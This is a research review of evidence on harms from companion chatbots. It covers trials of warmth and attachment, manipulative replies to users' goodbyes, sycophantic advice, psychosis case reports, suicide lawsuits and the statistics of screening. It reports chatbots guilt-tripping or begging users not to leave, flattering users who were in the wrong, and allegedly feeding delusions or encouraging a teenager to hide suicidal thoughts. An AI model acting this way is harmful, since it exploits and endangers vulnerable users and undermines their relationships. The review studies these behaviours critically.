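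People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but the gap shrank over the month and was only 4 points by the twentieth session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from rising ratings of the cold versions. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points in all. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies typically train models on people's preferences in single conversations, which would overstate how much users will value warmth a month later.

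Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by contrast. The average increase was 1.92 points a week across all versions, and the rise was faster with the warmer ones. Addiction researchers distinguish liking an activity from wanting it, since a gambler may feel driven to play long after gambling has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues see early signs of the same split in their results.

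These results at most suggest a parallel with addiction. The trial measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and the rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. People can feel sad when a holiday ends without being dependent on it. Participants were also paid, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have kept using the chatbot against their own wishes. Under the distinction drawn earlier, this kind of attachment is at most a symptom, not a harm.

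A behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end of the month, participants could finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had only one session, which suggests that some attachment had formed. But the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average.

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28, about halfway between the ordinary Llama model and the version that produced the most attachment. These results suggest that a rule that only toned down the most effusive chatbots could increase attachment by moving them closer to the peak.

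The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those assigned to politics, a difference about three times the effect of warmth. Outside a trial, users mostly choose their own topics, so a lonely person who confides in a mildly friendly assistant may come to rely on it more than a contented person who plans meals with a very friendly one. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

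### The dependency profile and the number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed over the month. They fitted one trend line to the person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and another to the person's separation distress. They then sorted people by whether each line went up or down:

- For 45.2%, liking and distress both rose.
- For 18.1%, both fell.
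- For 13.8%, liking rose while distress fell.
- For 23.0%, liking fell while distress rose. Kirk and colleagues describe this last pattern as a sign that dependency is forming.

The 23.0% does not measure how many people became dependent. A person could fit the profile with low distress throughout, as long as distress rose while enjoyment fell. The method also pulls each person's trend towards the group average, and average distress was rising, so someone whose distress barely changed could be classed as having rising distress. The profile leaves out people who became very attached and enjoyed the chatbot increasingly over time.

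The difference between versions is more informative than the total. Epidemiologists express such differences as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and unexposed groups. The number needed to harm was 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones, so the share of people who fitted the profile was about 4.3 percentage points higher with warm versions. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that about 21% of people with a cold version fitted the profile, and about 25% with a warm one. About five in six of the people who fitted it with a warm chatbot would therefore probably have done so with a cold one.

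Chance could explain much of that difference, which only just reached statistical significance in a two-sided test. The plausible range runs from about one extra person in 12 to almost no effect. The evidence is stronger for warmth and emotional topics together. The number needed to harm was 11, or about nine extra people in every hundred, when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. This combination is also the closest to how people use companion chatbots.

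The term "number needed to harm" is misleading here, because the "harm" is the profile itself, a pattern of slightly more sadness and slightly less enjoyment. A value of 11 for this pattern is a reason to follow people for longer, whereas the same value for bankruptcy would justify taking a product off the market at once.

### Effects on health

Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores. Warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health, in favour of the warm versions (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so a month of light use of a warm chatbot probably does little to help or harm the average adult's emotional or social health. The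 result also does not support companies that present warmth as good for users' well-being, although the warm versions did lift people's mood slightly just after a conversation.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had only one session, and the people who debated politics did slightly better than that one-session group. Talking about their feelings therefore doesn't seem to have made people worse off, though they may have missed a small benefit from debating politics for a month.

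An average effect of zero is compatible with serious harm to a few people. Suppose that warmth lowered emotional health by one standard deviation in 2% of users and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which is well inside the confidence interval, so the trial's result would look the same. The vulnerability account predicts this kind of pattern, so the null result is not evidence against that account.

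Crises are even harder to detect. Participants had a button for reporting harm but used it only for technical problems. When none of *n* people has an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, that upper limit is 0.15% over the month. At that rate, the 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week would have 1.2 million crises a month.

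The participants also spent little time with the chatbot. Over four weeks of weekday sessions, they talked to it for a total of between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, which a heavy user of a companion app could exceed in a weekend. Four weeks may also be too short to detect harm to friendships, which fade over months or years. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users again after almost a year on average, but they did not control how much people used it.

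### Voices, word games and time spent

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report another four-week trial, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They assigned 981 people to nine versions of a task using GPT-4o, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, about 11 per person per day.

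In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported small, mixed effects. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. In the October 2025 revision, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. These revised results should replace the March ones, which still circulate.

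Fang and colleagues' null result is compatible with the effects that Kirk and colleagues found. Giving a chatbot a pleasant voice is a smaller change than making a distant chatbot act like a friend. Fang and colleagues also had only about 109 people in each of their nine groups, while Kirk and colleagues had about 400 at each level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues found effects on attachment but, like Fang and colleagues, found none on loneliness.

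In both versions of Fang and colleagues' paper, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had worse outcomes, including more loneliness and emotional dependence. Because the researchers did not randomly assign usage time, this finding, like one from a survey, cannot show whether the extra time caused those outcomes.

Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether using one at all changed people's loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. But with about 78 people per group,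 the study could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.45 standard deviations, so it would probably have missed a smaller effect, good or bad.

The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. The chatbot may have made people more interested in human contact, or it may have left them wanting something it couldn't give. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also believed it had done more for their relationships, but they did not score higher on a separate scale of social health. Users' accounts of the benefits may therefore be unreliable, and so might their accounts of harm.

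*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on AI companions, reports that the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the study. This weakens the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. But these participants had signed up for a paid study and were randomly assigned to Replika, whereas most people who download it want a companion. Replika could still be strongly habit-forming for people who seek it out.

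Kraut and Yang found that people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants. This is compatible with Guingrich and Graziano's result, because taking a chatbot away from regular users is different from giving one to people who had not asked for it. Kraut and Yang's study also does not show which feature was responsible, since participants gave up the whole product. By contrast, *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to dependent users, cites Martin and colleagues (2026) as finding that chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. But it treats that work as observational, so the finding is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

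### Replies that keep people from leaving

A chatbot's reply when someone tries to leave is the clearest example of a feature that serves the company at the user's expense. To check how common manipulative replies were, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first had GPT-4o play a user in six companion apps, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, 200 times in each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. For example, the chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon or hint at something the user would miss.

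In five of the six apps, the rate of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose as well as a commercial one. A company can therefore offer a companion that does not send manipulative replies.

In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye 11.5% to 23.2% of the time. If the apps respond manipulatively to 37.4% of those goodbyes, they do so in roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations. The share is probably higher among heavy users, who said goodbye in more than half of their longest conversations.

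De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and the person could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both experiments.

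| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Extra time spent | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
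| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. De Freitas and colleagues' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages, which was close to zero after a neutral reply. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the conversation. The extra time is not a harm in itself, and participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, rather than because they needed to get to work or to bed. The delay could matter more to someone who uses the app many times a day, but the experiments did not measure repeated use.

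People stayed because the hint made them curious or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a later experiment, the hint did not change how much people enjoyed the chat. Banning such replies would therefore take little from the users they do not hurt, unlike banning warmth, which people like.

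Customers won't necessarily leave an app because it uses the tactic. The reply that kept people engaged longest was also one of the two that did not make them significantly more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that tested its replies only for engagement and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep that reply.

### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied flattery without simulated friendship. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side about half the time.

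In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined that they were the person at fault. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Both experiments randomly assigned people to receive flattering or non-flattering advice. After the live conversations, people with the flattering chatbot rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale than those with the other chatbot, and their willingness to apologise or make amends was about half a point lower. They also trusted their chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again.

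These results are stronger evidence of harm than a rise in chat time, because a person who won't apologise may damage a friendship. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after one conversation and did not check whether participants went on to apologise. They also compared flattery only with franker advice, not with receiving no advice. The frank advice may have made people more willing to apologise, while flattery had no effect. The design changed the outcome either way, but it is unclear from this comparison whether the flattering chatbot made people less willing to apologise than they would have been without a chatbot.

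Flattery is another case where users' preferences are a poor guide to their interests. Training a chatbot on users' ratings of the answers in this experiment would make it more flattering, just as training it on first impressions would make it warmer than people want after a month.

### Do vulnerable people respond more strongly?

On the interaction view, a feature should affect susceptible people more than others. To test this, researchers must compare the feature's effect in the two groups, not just how each group ends up. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found that people who tend to become attached to others ended up lonelier, and that those who trusted the chatbot more or had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent. These traits may identify people who need help, but the findings don't show that any version of the chatbot affected those people more.

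Suppose, as an invented example, that anxious people score 60 for dependence with a warm chatbot and 55 with a cold one, while everyone else scores 30 and 25. Anxiety predicts dependence very well, but warmth adds five points for everyone, which fits the product account. If anxious people instead scored 60 and 50, and everyone else scored 30 with either chatbot, warmth would affect only anxious people. Screening could identify the same people in both cases, but protecting them would address the whole effect of warmth only in the second.

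Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing whether individual vulnerability matters. Taking account of participants' personality, background and attitudes to AI barely changed the effect of flattery, and they concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible. This is evidence against the idea that flattery works only on a gullible few. It is weaker evidence about people with delusions or severe depression, because personality is not the same as illness and the experiments used everyday conflicts.

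De Freitas and colleagues found that a hint meant to keep people chatting worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. A brief chat is evidently enough, but this comparison doesn't show how the hint would affect users who have confided in a chatbot for a year. Guingrich and Graziano planned to compare vulnerable and less vulnerable people within their Replika group, but with 78 people, even an equal split could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. They did find that people who wanted company at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, while people who were lonely were not. A screen for loneliness might therefore miss some of the people most inclined to see a chatbot as humanlike.

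Kirk and colleagues' main analysis did not test whether lonely or depressed participants responded more strongly to warmth, and such a difference would have been difficult to detect even in a trial of that size. If one participant in ten is vulnerable, the margin of error for the difference in effect between vulnerable participants and everyone else is about 3.3 times the margin for the average effect. For emotional health, that margin would be about 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the average effect.

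Few people in crisis take part in any of these trials. Kirk and colleagues report excluding only those who failed checks of attention or engagement, but someone having a breakdown is unlikely to sign up for a month of paid sessions. Cheng and colleagues chose minor conflicts to avoid causing distress. Researchers also can't ethically assign a suicidal person to a chatbot they suspect of making things worse. *CoMPASS* avoids this problem by testing chatbots on simulated users who have cut themselves off from people and become almost totally dependent. This can show that a chatbot encourages extreme dependence, but not how often real users reach that state or what happens to them.

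A company could ethically run a much larger trial by giving some users a version that it expects to be safer. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If that were the rate on the current version, a trial with about 31,000 people on each version would have a good chance of detecting a fall by half. Detecting a 10% fall would take about a million people on each version. No university could run a trial that large, but it would involve only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. If the company also asked some participants about loneliness and mental health before the trial, it could find out whether the safer version helped vulnerable people most.

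## Case reports, users' own accounts and lawsuits

The trials were too small to detect rare crises, so the evidence on psychosis and suicide, the worst harms blamed on companion chatbots, comes mainly from individual cases that psychiatrists, journalists and lawyers have described.

A detailed case can show that something happens and how. Chat logs help because they record every message and its time, whereas patients usually have to reconstruct the start of an illness from memory. But a single case cannot show how often it happens, and rarely shows whether the person would have fallen ill anyway. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 160,000 people a year. Some of them would have spent whole nights talking to ChatGPT beforehand, since sleeplessness and withdrawal from other people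 are common early signs of psychosis.

Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a side effect ask whether the symptom began after the patient took the drug, got worse at higher doses, and faded when the patient stopped. The same questions are useful for judging whether a chatbot has harmed someone.

### A first psychosis after a year of use

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history and no drug use. She was unhappy in her marriage, had a two-year-old who was often ill, and was under pressure to return to a demanding job. About a year before she saw psychiatrists, she began asking a chatbot for emotional support. She felt better at first, and over several months her use grew from occasional chats to several hours a day, often late at night.

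Then the replies began to seem uncannily like what she wished her husband would say, and she concluded that he was secretly writing them. Later she believed that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. Her doctors ruled out intoxication and neurological disease. They gave her antipsychotic medication, restored her sleep, explained how chatbots work, cut down her use of them and offered psychotherapy. Her symptoms faded over the following weeks.

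The first two clues fit a chatbot effect, because the delusions came after the heavy use began and grew as the use intensified. The third is uninformative, because she started medication and slept properly at the same time as she cut back on the chatbot. The fact that the delusion was about a chatbot doesn't prove much either. People with psychosis had delusions about radios and televisions long before chatbots existed, and few psychiatrists would say that the radio made them ill. Treuer and Incze say that they cannot establish causation and that an emerging psychosis may lead someone to seek out a chatbot.

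She had no prior illness, but she did have risk factors. She was somewhat socially anxious and tended to withdraw under stress, and her mother had been treated for depression. Her medical records would probably not have shown that she was at risk, but questions about her sleep and hours of chatbot use might have, after some months of use.

Treuer and Incze cite one other report of a new psychosis after immersive chatbot use and describe the published evidence as preliminary. Such reports are a poor guide to who is at risk, because a doctor has more reason to write up a psychosis in a previously healthy professional than a relapse in someone with schizophrenia. Published reports therefore probably understate the share of cases with prior illness.

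### The feedback loop

The leading hypothesis about these cases is a feedback loop between an agreeable chatbot and a person prone to false beliefs. The user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot responds as though it could be true and adds detail. The user takes this as confirmation and returns with a firmer version, which the next reply builds on. The user also sees less of the friends who would have been sceptical, and sleeps less, which makes odd ideas harder to dismiss. Treuer and Incze connect this to older research which found that people prone to delusions tended to jump to conclusions and had trouble taking in evidence against a belief.

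An invented example shows how the two sides of the loop combine. A woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her neighbours are watching her. Each time the chatbot agrees, she raises the odds by half, and after ten such replies she is 87% sure. Someone who knows that the chatbot agrees with almost anything might raise the odds by only a tenth each time and end at 22%. If the chatbot agreed five times and disagreed five times, and the woman gave both equal weight, she would end where she began. But if she ignored the disagreement, she would end at 46%.

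Both accounts can therefore explain the loop. On the vulnerability account, the cause is how the woman weighs evidence, because many people use the same chatbot without losing touch with reality. On the product account, the cause is how often the chatbot agrees, which a company can change, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its overly agreeable update in April 2025. The experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues give the product account some support, since ordinary people also became surer that they were right, but being too sure of yourself in a quarrel is very different from psychosis.

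The software developer's case is incomplete evidence for the loop. Treuer and Incze say that she found the chatbot consistently validating, but they do not include its replies to her suspicions. The chatbot might have encouraged her belief about her husband or contradicted it to no effect. If it contradicted her, the company would have less to fix, though the hours of late-night use could still have harmed her by depriving her of sleep.

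### What users write about themselves

Users' own accounts cover many more people than the psychiatric literature, but seldom the worst outcomes, because people who have died cannot write about what happened and people in the middle of a psychosis rarely do. The largest study of such accounts, *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. It extracted 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a person and an AI companion, sorted them into ten roles, such as romantic partner, coach and guardian, and inferred benefits, harms and signs of addiction from what people had written.

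When the chatbot was a romantic partner, the most common signs included using it to change one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption of offline relationships and personal goals was more typical when it was a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). Under the distinction drawn earlier, disruption is a harm, while mood change and attachment are at most symptoms. A rule that covered only romantic chatbots might therefore miss some of the more damaging use.

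That conclusion is tentative because the posts may not represent users' experiences. People often write about being in love but have little reason to write about an AI coach that works well. About 62% of the posts came from the Replika community. Agarwal and colleagues included posts from the Character.AI community only if they were above a popularity threshold, which probably favoured dramatic or funny ones. The percentages describe what people post and cannot be read as risks for users of each kind of companion.

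Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, read a much smaller set more closely. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities in which people described addictive use, and found three types:

- **Escapist roleplay**, in which people lose themselves in stories they act out with a chatbot.
- **Pseudosocial companionship**, in which the chatbot stands in for a friend or partner.
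- **Epistemic rabbit holes**, in which people cannot stop pursuing questions and answers.

The types share what Shen and colleagues call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. This explanation concerns the product, but Shen's team also looked for personal risk factors and mental illness. Different remedies seemed to help different people. For example, replacing the chatbot with another activity may work better for people caught up in roleplay.

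Shen and colleagues present their study as evidence that chatbot addiction exists, because the symptoms people described match the standard components of addiction. The argument is partly circular because they searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept posts that fitted a definition based on those same components, which made a good match likely. The posts do show that some people report real trouble from chatbot use, including repeated failures to quit and conflict with the rest of their lives. Surveys are needed to estimate how many people have these problems.

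### Platform failures

For a third study, *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. The interviewees described sexual content they had not asked for, distress when a company changed or removed their companion, and safety features that made them feel judged. Many saw a risk of dependence but kept using their companions, relying on their own rules to limit that risk. They wanted neither a ban nor an unregulated market.

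Eom and colleagues openly challenge explanations that blame users' psychology, and their sample suits that purpose. They recruited unpaid volunteers from Reddit communities about AI companions, and acknowledge that such people are unusually reflective and articulate. People who had quit in disgust, or who were too unwell to volunteer, were unlikely to take part.

These users' accounts are more reliable for some harms than for others. A man whose chatbot sends him unwanted sexual messages can report directly what the product did. He is much less able to judge whether two years with a chatbot made him lonelier, because he can't know how lonely he would have been without it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that platforms fail their users in particular ways, but poor evidence about slow effects on mental health.

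They also bear on informed choice, the basis of responsible gambling. These users knew about the risks but did not stop. Eom and colleagues conclude that informing users is not enough. They do not discuss gambling, but Hancock and Smith made a similar objection to the Reno Model. A defender of informed choice could reply that people who understand a risk and accept it have made the kind of decision the model is meant to protect.

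### Garcia and Raine

Courts have to decide what caused the harm to one particular person, which researchers usually avoid doing. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of his long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

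The main early defence in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was free speech, not prior illness. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let most of the claims proceed. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This mattered because product-liability law does not clearly cover software.

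In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. In Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the family's lawyers call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They blame features of GPT-4o that they say OpenAI designed to create dependence, including a memory for intimate details, humanlike empathy and heightened sycophancy. They allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family and encouraged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from them.

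The family also claims that OpenAI could have intervened. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that its systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a related allegation that the company blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

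OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that began several years before he used it. The company also argued that he had misused the product, whose terms forbid using it for self-harm.

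More than 100 referrals is a lot, but the number is hard to interpret without the rest of the logs. The Raines describe thousands of chats, and say that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources and then continued with the subject. If that is right, the safeguard produced its message but failed to stop the conversation. A jury would need to read the full exchanges to judge which side has described them more fairly.

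### Prior illness and the foreseeable user

Even if OpenAI describes Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts correctly, they do not settle what caused his death, because a prior illness and a defective product can both be causes of the same death. In the first section's invented example, a feature tripled the risk for vulnerable users. Everyone harmed was vulnerable, but two in three of them would not have been harmed without the feature.

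American product-liability law broadly accepts this. In California, a plaintiff has to show that a design was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only one. Manufacturers are also expected to allow for foreseeable misuse. A company that sells pills in an easily opened bottle cannot defend itself by saying that toddlers were not meant to take them. The misuse defence is therefore strongest where the company had no reason to expect what the user did, but chatbot companies have reason to expect that distressed teenagers will confide in their products. The families still face a serious obstacle, because courts have traditionally treated suicide, with some exceptions, as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

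The two sides also dispute what OpenAI could foresee in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make about Adam Raine, because its evidence that he was vulnerable is what he told ChatGPT. It is a difficult legal question whether a company knows what a message says when only its software has read it.

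The philosophers Voinea, Register and colleagues make a moral version of the foreseeability argument in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). The title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people blamed for suicides among young men after it appeared in 1774. Unlike Goethe, who could not rewrite his book for a reader in despair or even know that the reader existed, AI companies can monitor conversations and change a chatbot after release. Voinea and colleagues therefore hold them responsible for broadly foreseeable harm, even though they cannot control every reply. The argument is convincing when a company could see a crisis and did nothing, but less so when the signs were faint. Monitoring private conversations closely enough to catch faint signs also has drawbacks.

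Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, a legal scholar, would go further and treat features that encourage addiction as design defects in themselves. *Addictive by Design?* (Steigman, 2026) summarises her argument that lawsuits could set safety standards before legislators do, and could also uncover information that helps legislators write better laws. Plaintiffs would still need to prove that a feature is addictive and did harm, and the trials so far offer little such proof.

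Companies can also use evidence of a plaintiff's vulnerability to argue that something else caused the harm. In California's trials over social media, the two sides have disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Excluding such evidence could make a product look like the only cause, but admitting it could lead jurors to think that a child from a violent home has no claim, even though a risky product may hurt such a child most.

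### Later suits

More recent lawsuits involve users with and without a known mental illness. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a California man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, say he had no history of mental health problems. They allege that over three months ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) add that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They filed the suit in October 2026 along with two others, whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT made them psychotic.

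If the Habib family's account is accurate, screening for a diagnosis would not have identified their son. He may still have been vulnerable despite having no known psychiatric history, since teenagers often hide distress from their parents. The mix of plaintiffs is also weak evidence of who is at risk in general, because lawyers choose cases they think they can win, and a client with full chat logs and no psychiatric record is easier to represent than one with a long history of illness.

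In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also allege that the products make users dependent through sycophancy and by imitating human emotion. A claim about misleading the public generally does not require proof that a chatbot caused any one death, so the states may avoid the question of causation on which the family suits depend.

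### Where the cases stand

Garcia's case ended in a settlement, so no jury decided whether Character.AI's design had contributed to her son's death. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and companies can settle for other reasons, such as the cost of a trial. Harrison Dupré reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The new suits from October are likely to join them. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

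A federal judge has also allowed a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg to continue. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the suit overlapped with another in state court. The ruling did not address what caused the deaths.

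The lawsuits may contribute more to research through the documents they uncover than through their verdicts. When they asked for the cases to be coordinated, the plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected to examine terabytes of data. Internal tests could show whether OpenAI knew that a feature affected vulnerable users more than others, a difference that no outside trial has been able to measure. Researchers will learn this only if the documents become public, and a settlement before trial could keep many of them private.

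## How well screening finds users at risk

Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's software detected how serious his conversations had become but the company let them continue. If so, he was identified as at risk but not helped. To prevent harm, a company has to identify the right people early enough and then do something that helps them. Gambling companies have tried to do both for years, so most of the evidence comes from them.

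### Why most flags can be wrong

A screen's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. A company also needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged user is at risk. This depends on how common the risk is as well as on the screen's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose that 0.15% of one million users, or 1,500 people, are at risk. OpenAI estimates that the same share of its users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A screen with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 1,350 of the 1,500 and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of the users it flagged would be at risk.

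The same screen does much better where the risk is more common:

| Share of users at risk | At-risk users found, per million users | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 96% |

A screen that works well in a psychiatric clinic may therefore work badly on the general public. When a risk is rare, reducing false alarms improves the positive predictive value far more than finding the remaining cases. In the first row, finding all 1,500 people at risk would raise that value only from 12% to 13%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 57%.

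Staff could check each flag before anyone acts on it, but with 800 million weekly users, this screen would produce about nine million flags a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 19,000 full-time staff.

False alarms also add up over time. If each user who is not at risk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm every week, 41% of them would get at least one within a year. In practice, the screen would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as a novelist writing about a suicide, so it would affect fewer people but bother them constantly.

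### Gambling limits as a screen

The simplest way to screen gamblers is to flag anyone who gambles more than a set amount. *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits* (Dowling, Youssef and colleagues, 2021) used surveys from Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory to find the amounts that best separated harmed gamblers from the rest. It counted anyone who reported at least two of the seven consequences in the Problem Gambling Severity Index as harmed. The best cut-offs were gambling 20 to 30 times a year and spending A$380 to A$615 a year, along with limits on the share of income spent and the number of types of gambling.

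Gamblers who exceeded these limits were 3 to 20 times as likely to be harmed as those who did not, but only 7% to 12% of those over the limits were harmed. Dowling and colleagues then tried lower limits, which caught more of the harmed gamblers but raised more false alarms, and higher limits, which did the reverse. Across all the limits and samples, the positive predictive value (the share of gamblers over the limit who were harmed) ranged from 3.4% to 21.4%.

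About 99% of people within the limits were unharmed, compared with about 98% of the whole population. A screen that flagged nobody would therefore have been right almost as often about the people it cleared.

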